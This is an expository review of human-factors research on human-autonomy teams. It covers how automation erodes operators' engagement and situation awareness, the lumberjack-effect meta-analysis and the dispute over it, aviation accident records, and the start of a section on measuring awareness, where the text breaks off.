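# Dividing work in human-autonomy teams so that people stay engaged and aware of the situation

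## What engagement and situation awareness are, and how automation erodes them

In a human-autonomy team, at least one person and one autonomous agent hold distinct roles and depend on each other to reach a shared goal. An autonomous agent is a machine that chooses among courses of action with some independence. Pilots, plant operators, drivers, doctors and software engineers all work with such agents. In many of these teams, the agent does most of the routine work while the person supervises and steps in when it fails. Research in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, suggests that people are poorly suited to this job. The longer and better the agent works, the less they watch it and the less they know about the state of the task, and they then take over badly.

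Engagement is the attention and mental effort a person puts into a task at a given moment. Situation awareness is perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A person is out of the loop when they no longer follow an automated task well enough to notice a failure or take over.

An operator in a chemical plant's control room might watch over an agent that runs a batch reactor, ready to take over if something goes wrong. The reaction gives off heat, and the agent adjusts the flow of raw material and cooling water throughout the batch. Ten minutes in, the cooling pump starts to lose pressure. The agent compensates by gradually opening the cooling valve, so the temperature stays flat and the main display shows no problem. At sixty minutes the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to climb, an alarm sounds and the agent gives up control. The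 operator, who was filling in a maintenance form, has perhaps four minutes to find and fix the problem.

The plant is invented, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned of this mechanism in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control.

### Automation, autonomy and the team

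The reactor could also run on plain automation, which carries out fixed functions, such as opening the cooling valve whenever the temperature passes a set point. The agent in the example, by contrast, can slow the feed or postpone a step of the recipe when cooling alone is not enough. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction. In its account, automation does a narrow task under conditions set in advance, while autonomy makes decisions independently of human control, may respond to situations that nobody designed it for, and has some authority to direct its own actions.

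Lyons and colleagues illustrate the boundary between automation and autonomous agents with a pilot's view of two machines. A pilot treats even a very sophisticated autopilot as part of the aircraft's controls, and sets a heading much as one picks a floor in an elevator. The same pilot would recoil if a drone replaced a trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. The pilot can easily check what the autopilot does, but has to believe that the drone will act well at a critical moment. Lyons and colleagues concede that the boundary depends on the observer, since both machines run on algorithms. It still matters to a designer, because the harder a machine's next action is to predict, the more the person needs to know about its goals and limits. Much of the older research used plain automation. It applies to agents insofar as the person's job is still to watch and step in, and agents probably make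 that job harder.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a person and a machine a team. A 2023 review, *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, limits the term to the most interdependent kind of collaboration, with a social bond added. That standard is demanding, since people tend to view AI as a subordinate rather than a true teammate, according to a 2026 review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*. The definition used here requires interdependence but not a social bond. Teammates are interdependent when one needs, or could use, another's information, action or support. By this definition, the operator and the reactor agent are a team because the operator relies on the agent for control and the agent relies on the operator for rescue. The team is badly designed, though, because the two exchange nothing for an hour.

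### Situation awareness, engagement and their neighbours

Mica Endsley, whose model of situation awareness is the most widely used, divides it into three levels. Perception is seeing that the reactor's cooling valve is 85 percent open. Comprehension is understanding that a valve this far open, at this point in the batch, means the water supply is weak. Projection is expecting the valve to reach its limit in about ten minutes and the temperature to rise after that. An operator who never looks at the valve has none of the three, because comprehension and projection depend on perception. An operator who looks at the valve but doesn't know how far open it should be by now reaches only the first level.

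Critics warn that explaining errors by a loss of situation awareness can be circular. An investigator sees that an operator responded wrongly, concludes that the operator had lost situation awareness, and then gives that loss as the reason for the wrong response. This is a fair criticism of many accident reports, but it applies less when researchers measure awareness separately from performance, as they can in a simulator.

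Engagement is different from awareness, and it is always directed at a particular task. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 in clear weather. The crew was concentrating on a light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. The crew was engaged, but with the light rather than the altitude.

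Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to what that person can give, so the same alarm can be a light load for a veteran and a heavy one for a trainee. Vigilance is the capacity to keep attention on a source where very little happens, so as to catch the rare event. Poor vigilance can accompany high workload, even though a person watching a quiet screen does almost nothing. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies in which monitoring was stressful and mentally demanding, which a designer would miss by counting only the operator's actions.

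Lyons and colleagues define trust as the willingness to accept vulnerability in the expectation of a good outcome. In *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, Midwood (2026) sets calibrated trust as the goal, meaning reliance that matches what the system can do in the circumstances. People who trust the system too little leave useful functions switched off and give themselves needless work, while those who trust it too much monitor it less and intervene late.

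### The four stages and the degree of automation

How much a person disengages from a task depends on which parts of it the machine does. The usual scheme for describing those parts comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do more or less of each stage. For example, designers can build a device for people with diabetes to stop at any of the four.

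| Stage | What the device does | What the patient still does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads blood sugar every few minutes and sounds an alert when it leaves the safe range | Works out the cause, decides on a dose, injects it |
| Analysing information | Diagnoses the pattern, for instance a meal without enough insulin, and forecasts the next hour | Decides on a dose, injects it |
| Choosing an action | Recommends a dose | Accepts, changes or rejects the dose, injects it |
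| Carrying out the action | Delivers the dose through a pump | Watches, and steps in if the device fails |

The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does. It rises when the machine takes on later stages of the task or has more authority within a stage. A device that lists three reasonable doses leaves more to the patient than one that names a single dose, which in turn leaves more than one that gives the dose unless the patient objects within a minute.

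Parasuraman and colleagues meant the scheme to help decide what to automate and how far. They observe that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so they judge a design first by its effects on the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. Their secondary criteria are the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports that several authors object to such levels of automation, arguing that they lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed division of work, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Endsley and the engineer David Kaber reply that the levels give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and can change during operation. The reply seems sound but incomplete. A table like the one above is useful for describing a division of work, but it doesn't show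 how patient and device should inform or correct each other.

The level of automation can change. In adaptive automation, the system decides when a task moves between human and machine, while in adaptable automation, the human decides. A takeover is any transfer of a task from the machine to the human, whether planned or forced.

Designers also have to distinguish between performance before and after a takeover. Routine performance is how well the human and machine do together while the machine works as intended. Return-to-manual performance is how well the person does the task after the machine has failed. More automation tends to improve routine performance, but it also makes people more dependent on the machine, so return-to-manual performance may get worse. Researchers call this tradeoff the lumberjack effect. The National Academies cite a 2014 analysis of it by Onnasch and colleagues.

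### How a person drifts out of the loop

Awareness begins to erode when the operator's role changes from controlling to monitoring. Someone who controls a reactor by hand plans, decides, acts and sees the result, while someone who monitors it only scans the instruments and compares them with remembered values. Control produces awareness as a by-product. Bainbridge observed that experienced operators keep in mind mainly predictions and decisions about the process, which they can use in their next move, rather than raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, so manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. The operator in the example had been in the room for an hour, but had made no decisions and so had little to build on.

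When automation takes over an operator's role, the operator also loses feedback. An operator working the cooling valve by hand would have noticed having to open it again and again, but the display shows a flat line for the same hour. Poor interfaces make this worse. Gouraud and colleagues describe the crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, where the pilots set their descent in the wrong units and the aircraft came down far more steeply than they expected. The selection button showed which unit was active, but the display did not. The display lacked transparency, which is the degree to which an agent shows what it is doing, why, what it will do next and how sure it is. The National Academies point out that transparency helps only once the person is looking.

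Operators also stop paying attention. Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Managers have tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Incident records are consistent with the experiments. In an analysis of NASA's aviation incident database cited by Gouraud and colleagues, 77% of the cases with suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. Because the analysts selected those cases for over-reliance, the figure cannot show how often vigilance fails in general.

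Operators trust automation more the longer it runs without failing, and that trust is usually justified. But some aviation systems fail only about once in ten million hours, and their operators come to underestimate the chance of failure. They put less effort into monitoring, which human factors researchers call complacency. Poor feedback can evidently lead to too little trust as well as too much. Operators at a power plant told one researcher that they generally avoided the higher levels of automation because they did not know what the system was doing.

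When monitoring no longer holds operators' attention, they turn it to other things. Employers often want this, since the usual purpose of automation is to free people for other work, and the maintenance form in the example was part of the operator's job. When there is no other work, operators' minds wander to matters unrelated to the task. In a simulator, pilots' minds wandered more often when automation was high and they were not interacting with the system. Gouraud and colleagues describe a theory in which mind wandering reinforces itself. A person who takes in less information forms a poorer picture of the situation, which makes the situation less able to hold their attention, so they take in even less. Gouraud and colleagues leave open whether complacency causes mind wandering or the other way round.

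Skill erodes last, over a much longer period. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with very few actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Without practice, operators first lose their sense of how large an adjustment to make and when, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a novice when taking over. If the output then swings, the expert may not know whether a fault in the plant or their own last correction caused it. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because how easily people recall something depends on how often they use it.

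These steps do not form a strict sequence. Complacency may come before or after mind wandering, and a newcomer may never have learned the skill. The National Academies group the causes into problems with monitoring, vigilance and trust; poor feedback from opaque systems; and lower engagement when the machine does more. The right design change depends on the cause. A better display would have shown the reactor operator the open valve, but it would not have restored a skill that the operator had stopped practising.

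Bainbridge's paper built an argument about design on these observations. She wrote that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks amount to watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Watching is close to impossible, because people cannot keep up the watch and nobody can check in real time the decisions of a computer installed to decide faster and better than a person. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, since something is already wrong, but the job gives operators no chance to acquire that skill. The irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, take "irony" in this sense to mean a solution that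 increases the problem, and apply it to the discipline's other standard remedies, such as procedures and training.

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley restated the problem for newer systems as the automation conundrum. As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation, which makes them less likely to be able to take over. Neither Endsley's version nor Bainbridge's holds everywhere. Bainbridge noted that frequent alarms keep a plant's operators in practice, and that a machine can shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Her argument applies to processes that someone must keep running through a failure, most clearly to an aircraft in flight.

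### What an "optimal" level can mean

An inverted U is the curve most often proposed to describe how much involvement is best for performance. It goes back to the Yerkes-Dodson law, which holds that performance is best at a moderate level of arousal (the body's readiness to respond) and worse on either side. Many authors have applied the same shape to workload. According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, a 2026 review, moderate demands keep an operator focused, while easy tasks cause boredom and hard ones cause overload, and errors rise at both extremes. Young and Stanton point out in *Attention and automation* that automation can cut workload considerably, which is not necessarily good if the workload was already manageable.

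This is a reasonable description but a flawed design target, partly because arousal and workload are different quantities, so knowing the level of arousal at which performance peaks does not identify the best level of workload. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a 2024 review of a widely used multitasking flight simulation, cites studies that found the best performance at 60 to 70 percent of maximum arousal, but it is hard to see how a control room designer could use that number.

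Dehais, Lafont and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, criticize the theory that usually accompanies the inverted U curve, which holds that the mind has limited resources and fails when a task uses them up. This theory does not explain why minds wander during easy monitoring, when resources should be plentiful, or why people with a larger working memory overlook unexpected events as often as others do. Dehais and colleagues keep the inverted U but argue that it arises because too little or too much of the chemical messengers dopamine and noradrenaline depresses activity in the prefrontal cortex, the brain region that directs attention and planning.

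They change the number of dimensions, plotting engagement on one axis and arousal on the other, and place the known forms of failure on the resulting map. A person whose mind wanders has low engagement and low arousal. A person who has given up on a task that looks hopeless also has low engagement, but high arousal. Two failures occur at high engagement: perseveration, where a crew presses on with a bad-weather landing it should abandon, and failing to hear an alarm while absorbed in something else. They describe the map as conceptual, and it gives no thresholds. It does show why "raise engagement" is an inadequate instruction. More to do might help the bored operator, but it would probably overwhelm the one who has given up, and the crew set on landing needs to abandon that goal.

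A more useful meaning of "optimal" starts from the failure. The person should be engaged enough to notice the failure and act on it, without being overloaded. The lower limit can be written as a condition on time:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

Suppose a reactor operator is working on a form when a pump fails. The operator needs one minute to turn to the console, three to trace the fault to the pump, and one to start the backup. This takes five minutes, but the plant allows only four, so the operator's engagement was too low. The same level of engagement would have been enough for a process that allowed ten minutes.

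Monitoring takes effort, which limits how closely operators should watch an automated system. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's. An operator who shadowed the reactor agent's every action would have the same extra work, and the plant would gain little from the agent.

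Designs can differ considerably between the limits. Midwood describes a "dynamic region" that shifts with the pilot's state and the mission, and rejects minimum workload as the goal. The National Academies expect awareness to be low during normal operation of highly automated systems, and call for ways to rebuild it quickly when something unusual happens. This approach depends on shortening the time people need to understand the situation, whereas other designs try to keep them involved throughout.

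Some failures happen too quickly for even an operator who has been in control all along to respond in time. Bainbridge gave the example of a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, which can go from normal to dangerous within a few seconds and without warning. For such cases she recommended a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

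## How far engagement and awareness fall when a machine does the work

### An early experiment on watching instead of deciding

Much of the later work on the out-of-the-loop problem builds on an experiment that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995. Participants chose between driving routes with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of automation. At the lowest level, the participant chose alone. At the second, the program recommended a route and the participant decided. At the third, the program acted once the participant agreed. At the fourth, it acted unless the participant objected, and at the fifth, it chose and acted without the participant. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to choose by themselves.

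Participants understood the situation best when they had worked by hand, worst when they had only watched full automation, and somewhere in between at the intermediate levels. They could still report what was on the screen about as well as before, but they were worse at working out what it meant. Participants who had been less aware before the failure also took longer to decide after it.

This detail is why Endsley and Kiris blamed passive processing rather than inattention. If the participants had stopped looking, their perception should have dropped first, and the experiment gave them no other task to turn to. They apparently took in the information but did less with it. Endsley and Kiris called passive processing only the most likely cause, which seems right, since they inferred it from the participants' answers.

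In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) describe the passive role as accepting or rejecting what another controller does. A driver who plans a route has to know which roads are closed, but a driver who accepts a suggested route only has to find nothing wrong with it. Someone who approves an AI agent's proposed steps one by one is in much the same position as the driver who accepts the route.

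Kaber and Endsley also ran an experiment, but its results were less clear. Thirty students had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. There were always too many to remove them all, so the students needed a strategy. The experiment covered ten ways for student and computer to divide four functions: monitoring the screen, working out options, picking one and carrying it out. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the computer returned full control to the student three times, for a minute each. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen at random moments and asked the students what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

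The students dealt with the most boxes when the computer only helped carry out their choices. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer worked out options together, possibly because this overloaded them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), which apparently describes the same thirty students, reports that awareness was higher when the computer made the choices. Recovery was worse when the computer had been carrying out the actions.

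This result seems to conflict with the navigation experiment, where handing over decisions lowered awareness. The most likely explanation is time pressure. Students with too many boxes to handle could use the seconds they saved to look around, while participants choosing a route were not short of time. The failures also differed. A student who loses the computer's help three times in ten minutes soon expects it, so the box experiment provides little evidence about unexpected failures.

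### Eighteen experiments taken together

A single experiment of this size cannot settle much, so Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis of the lumberjack effect, the tradeoff between performance in routine operation and performance when people must take back manual control. The effect is named for the idea that a taller tree has farther to fall. To be included, an experiment had to compare at least two degrees of automation.

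The original papers rarely reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at zero, and again on each outcome. Two conditions shared a rank on an outcome unless they differed significantly. Onnasch and colleagues then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It is +1 when both rankings run in the same order, –1 when they run in opposite orders and 0 when they are unrelated. They averaged tau across experiments, giving each one equal weight.

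Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and only the most automated one leaves people significantly worse at doing the task by hand. Three aids make three pairs. In two of the pairs, more automation goes with worse performance, and in the third the aids are tied. With the usual correction for ties,

tau = (0 – 2) / √(3 × 2) = –.82

In the numerator, 0 is the number of pairs in which more automation went with better performance, and 2 is the number in which it went with worse performance. In the denominator, 3 is the number of pairs, and 2 is the number not tied on performance.

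The averages came out as follows. The p values are one-tailed, meaning that the test looked for an effect only in the predicted direction.

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | p | How the experiments divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | .0005 | 12 better, 3 no relation, 1 worse |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | –.34 | .031 | 5 worse, 3 roughly no relation, 1 better |
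| Subjective workload | 12 | –.24 | .056 | 6 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | –.29 | .049 | 5 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |

The benefit is much better supported than the other results. Return-to-manual performance and awareness declined, as expected, but the evidence for both declines is weak. A two-tailed test, which also allows for an effect in the opposite direction, would roughly double their p values, and neither would meet the customary .05 threshold. A one-tailed test is defensible because theory predicted the direction in advance, but two of the 11 experiments that measured awareness found that it rose.

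These numbers also don't measure the size of the fall. A tau of –1 means that performance got significantly worse at every step up in automation, whether by half a second or by a minute. Only the individual experiments show how many more seconds a plant operator will need after a failure, and that number depends on the task.

The awareness figure has another weakness. Some experiments questioned people to test what they knew, but others counted errors, such as missing a problem that the machine had failed to flag or following its wrong advice. Onnasch and colleagues treated these errors as indirect signs of lost awareness. This reasoning is circular in the same way that critics object to in accident reports, because it uses an error as evidence of the lost awareness that is supposed to explain the error.

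Onnasch and colleagues also checked whether the tradeoff depended on display quality, the number of tasks or participants' expertise. They found no such dependence, but with so few experiments they could easily have missed one, and they were reluctant to conclude that good displays make no difference.

### When the machine starts to choose the action

The tradeoff looked far sharper in six experiments that compared aids that analyse a situation with aids that choose an action. Onnasch and colleagues report an average tau there of +.68 for routine performance and –.90 for return-to-manual performance. They attribute this to people remembering and understanding better what they have produced themselves, so that someone who still chooses the action keeps a grasp of the situation that someone who is given the decision does not. They advise leaving people some part in choosing and carrying out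 actions wherever return-to-manual performance matters.

The –.90 has become influential, but it rests on only two of the six experiments, because the others have no value for return-to-manual performance in the meta-analysis. The two values are –.82 and –1. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both experiments in Berlin, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. (The +.68 has a smaller problem, since the six values behind it average about +.74.) Two experiments from one laboratory may suggest a boundary but are hardly enough to establish it for aircraft and power stations.

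One of the two is *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), in which 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. When a valve leaked or jammed, or a sensor broke, the student had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected subsystem by hand for the sixty seconds the repair took. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

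Some students worked without help. The others had one of three aids: the first diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the student confirmed. The aids improved performance on both the main and the secondary tasks and lowered workload. When the students had to go back to manual work, only those who had used the third aid had trouble. In this study, then, the trouble began when the machine carried out actions, one stage later than the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues propose.

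By contrast, Manzey and colleagues found overreliance at every degree of automation, with students accepting diagnoses without checking them properly. In two earlier studies from the same group, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Letting the person choose the action therefore does not protect against a wrong diagnosis that the person does not check.

Experiments with wrong advice give the boundary somewhat broader support. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on the wing or tailplane. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the aid that recommended an action. Pilots tended to follow that aid even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted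 it. In a command-and-control task by Rovira and colleagues, wrong advice also hurt performance most when the aid gave one specific recommendation.

In a counterexample from Lorenz and colleagues, people recovered better after losing an aid that carried out actions unless they vetoed them than after losing one that recommended actions. They had spent more time cross-checking the diagnoses of the aid that acted, which suggests that how people use the time a machine gives them can matter as much as what the machine does. However, they had a fixed interval in which to veto, which may have given them more time to check, and practice effects were strong.

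### The dispute over professional crews

Only four of the 18 experiments behind this evidence had participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, made this central to their criticism of the lumberjack effect. They separated those four experiments from the rest and added one of their own, with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator.

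The tradeoff largely disappeared. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots did better on routine performance with more automation. Among air traffic controllers, automation was unrelated to any measure. Neither of the two experiments with military personnel showed a loss of awareness, and in one of them routine performance was worse with more automation. In the nuclear experiment, awareness rose with automation, while routine performance and workload were unrelated to it. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that predictions based on levels of automation might hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that designers of complex systems should not rely on them.

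They were right about the participants, but five experiments are a weak basis for denying the effect. Only the one with air traffic controllers has a value for return-to-manual performance, the half of the tradeoff that matters most for safety. Several of the zeros also come from very small samples. One of the military experiments had six participants, and the other had three in each automation condition. Because the coding counts any difference short of significance as a tie, a small enough experiment will almost always produce a zero, whether or not the effect is real.

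The nuclear experiment is the best test of real crews in this dispute. Eight crews ran test procedures on a plant's pressure relief system, once by hand and three times with a computerised procedure system at increasing degrees of automation. In each run a valve failed to close. The crews handled the fault about equally well in all four conditions. When Jamieson and Skraaning published the full study in 2019, they wrote that it gave the lumberjack model no support.

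Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections. The most important was that the failure was in a plant valve, while the procedure system kept working throughout. Testing whether people depended too much on the procedure system would have required that system to fail. An aid that helps people manage faults could well improve their handling of one if the aid itself keeps working.

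Given this objection, the experiment does not refute the lumberjack effect. It is still relevant to a plant designer, because operators have to catch faults in the plant while their aids are working, and these crews showed no detectable harm from having a checklist automated.

The measure of awareness was doubtful too. The operators rated how important various plant parameters were, but as Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators also filled in the questionnaire at the end of the run, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong. The answers are therefore little evidence of what they knew when the valve stuck.

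Wickens and colleagues are right that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in handling the fault. But low statistical power doesn't explain the rise in awareness, for which Jamieson and Skraaning report a partial eta squared of 0.30. This means that the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation left after removing other known sources. If the awareness result is misleading, the problem is the questionnaire rather than the sample.

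Wickens and colleagues add that the experiment did not measure routine performance, as Jamieson and Skraaning stated in 2019. This makes the earlier comparison puzzling, because Jamieson and Skraaning had entered a zero for routine performance in what appears to be the same experiment. In any case, an experiment that does not measure the benefit of automation cannot show whether its benefits and drawbacks trade off.

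Last, Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning should have given more weight to the crews' own ratings. The crews rated themselves as more out of the loop when the automation did more. This is the least convincing of the five objections. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness agreed very poorly with objective tests, so the crews' ratings are only weak evidence for the lumberjack effect.

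Other studies of professionals suggest that expertise does not remove the problem. In the icing study, working pilots followed wrong advice, with worse results when the aid recommended an action. Both sides of the dispute list this study only under routine performance, where it counts purely as a benefit of automation. Gouraud and colleagues describe two further studies with air traffic controllers. In one, controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft. In the other, they were slower to answer questions about the traffic and recalled less of it as the load rose. Neither compared degrees of automation, so they are evidence about passive watching in general, not about the tradeoff.

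Jamieson and Skraaning also make an argument that does not depend on the nuclear data. Several airlines defined a simple scale of automation levels for their pilots and then dropped it, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in different combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, nobody said the levels were useful. These are good reasons to distrust the scale as a design tool, but they have no bearing on whether a pilot who watches for three hours loses track of the flight.

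It is therefore still reasonable to expect the lumberjack effect in professional crews, but there is no reliable estimate of its size. Wickens and colleagues themselves call its application to complex workplaces an open question. An experiment to settle it would need at least two degrees of automation, a support system that fails without warning, and far more than eight crews. It would also have to test what the crew knows about the state of the plant when the system fails.

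### Where attention goes

Researchers have studied disengagement itself by examining what people detect, where they look and what they are thinking about, because awareness scores show only its result.

In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), which Gouraud and colleagues describe, people without pilot training worked on a flight simulation with three tasks: keeping a target on track, managing fuel and watching gauges for faults. They caught over 70% of the faults when they watched the gauges themselves. Their detection rate dropped substantially when automation took over the gauges and they had to catch its failures, unless supervising the automation was their only task.

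This does not contradict the navigation experiment, in which awareness fell although there was nothing else to do, because the two experiments measured different things. Catching a failed gauge requires little more than looking at it at the right time, so people miss it mainly when other work competes for their attention. Understanding what the situation means takes active thought, which can lapse even while a person is looking. A designer who removes all the operator's other duties may therefore reduce missed failures without preventing the loss of awareness.

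Eye movements fit this account. In several studies, operators looked at the original sources of information less often when automation was on than when they worked by hand. Some of this reduction is sensible, and the harm depends on whether the operator still looks often enough to catch a failure in time.

A pilot can also look at the right instrument while thinking about something else. Casner and Schooler ran the simulator study that linked pilots' mind wandering to high automation, and Gouraud and colleagues describe it. Pilots flew the approach, the phase before landing, by following a series of beacons at altitudes that an air traffic controller gave them. They had to report their position along the way, and at set times the experimenters asked them what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered during the time that automation freed, which designers usually hope pilots will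 use to plan the rest of the flight. Pilots whose minds had wandered also forgot to make some of the reports.

This is probably the most direct evidence that automation lowers engagement in skilled people, but it needs two qualifications. First, minds often wander anyway. People spent between 24% and 60% of the time on unrelated thoughts across the studies that Gouraud and colleagues collect, so a figure for automated work can't be interpreted without a comparison with manual work. Second, minds wander more on tasks that are easy, long or familiar, whether or not a machine is involved. Since automation tends to make work easier and more monotonous, it is difficult to tell whether the machine itself or the resulting boredom is responsible. The distinction may not matter much to a designer, except that a boring manual task would have the same problem.

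*Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness. Yet 45% reported more complacency, 21% reported relying on it too much, and 15% reported mind wandering and driving while fatigued. These are self-reports, and the figures for complacency and mind wandering may well be too low, because drivers whose minds wander are not well placed to say how often it happens.

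Endsley takes seriously the drivers who felt more aware, and suggests that automation makes awareness more variable. Drivers who no longer have to steer can look around and notice more, but at other times the same drivers drift off or pick up a phone. This would help explain why experiments disagree. Awareness would look higher in a short test on alert participants than in a long test with distractions.

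Average awareness is a poor guide to safety when awareness varies over time. Suppose automation makes a driver more aware for fifty minutes of an hour and almost oblivious for the other ten. The driver's average awareness may rise, but if the automation fails during those ten minutes, the driver won't be ready to take over. Endsley argues that people often cannot tell when their awareness is low, so they do not know when to pay closer attention.

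### The accident record and the automation conundrum

Accidents involve real crews and real consequences, which the laboratory evidence lacks. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013. The count comes from Gawron (2019), who lists each accident in *Automation in Aviation*.

Several entries match the theory closely. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 near San Francisco lost power in one engine while the autopilot was flying. The autopilot compensated until it could correct no further, which hid the approaching loss of control from the crew. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft went into a high-speed dive, but the crew recovered. In 2013, an Asiana pilot at San Francisco accidentally switched off automatic speed control. The crew failed to monitor their airspeed, and the aircraft crashed.

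Gawron's entries for two other accidents do not describe a crew that had lost interest in watching a machine. In 2005 a Southwest 737 ran off the end of a runway in Chicago because the pilots were slow to use reverse thrust. In a 1994 crash at Roselawn, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled abruptly after flying into ice more severe than its certification covered.

The list is also a set of examples, drawn largely from a 1996 report by a team at the US Federal Aviation Administration. It mixes crashes with incidents that the crew caught in time, such as an aircraft that nearly landed three miles short at Gatwick. Of the 26 entries, 24 date from 1996 or earlier because of when the team was collecting cases, so the dates are not evidence that the problem has since faded. The list gives no accident rate, because it lacks the number of flights and a comparison with less automated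 aircraft. It does show that trained crews lose track of what automated aircraft are doing outside the laboratory, sometimes fatally.

In the same 1996 review, as Gawron summarises it, incorrect settings appeared in 28% of reports and lack of awareness of the current automation mode in only 6%. The reviewers suspected that the 6% figure was too low, since people find it hard to report something they were not aware of. In one report, a crew missed an altitude by 1,000 feet while the captain was programming the flight computer.

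Both the experiments and the accidents fit Endsley's automation conundrum, in which adding automation and making it more reliable leave operators less able to take over. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, she explains that more automation can mean a machine takes on more functions, runs for longer periods, works at a higher level or carries out longer sequences of tasks without a person.

The evidence for these parts is uneven. The meta-analysis found that the degree of automation had a modest negative effect on average, but it did not test duration, and most of its experiments used students in sessions far shorter than a working life with a machine. The earlier Berlin studies that Manzey and colleagues review give some support for the role of reliability. Participants who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnosis without proper checks than those who had seen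 it fail in training. In Manzey and colleagues' own second experiment, a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did, but operators of the most reliable machines seldom see a failure.

Endsley expects artificial intelligence to make the conundrum worse. AI can work in a wider range of situations than older automation, so people will supervise higher degrees of automation for longer. Its reasoning is hard to inspect. It may also change as it learns, so even an attentive supervisor's understanding of it can go out of date. This is a plausible extrapolation from older machines, but the experiments behind it used aids whose behaviour stayed the same across trials, so they cannot show how much awareness people lose when the agent keeps changing.

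## Measuring engagement and situation awareness

A designer who suspects that an agent is pushing its operator out of the loop has to measure engagement and awareness separately, because either can fall while the other stays high. The Eastern Airlines crew worked hard on a cockpit light and didn't notice their aircraft descending. *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* (2024) cites a similar finding from real flights, where a brain-wave index of engagement rose in difficult conditions, yet pilots missed more of the sounds they were supposed to detect. Conversely, an experienced reactor operator might glance at three instruments every few minutes, let their mind wander in between, and still know what the plant is doing.

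Poor situation awareness and low engagement also need different remedies. An operator who watches closely but misreads the cooling valve needs a better display or better training, but neither helps much if the operator has stopped looking.

### Freezing the task and asking questions

The best-tested measure of awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley published in 1988. An experimenter stops a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks what the person knows. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, recommends roughly this procedure:

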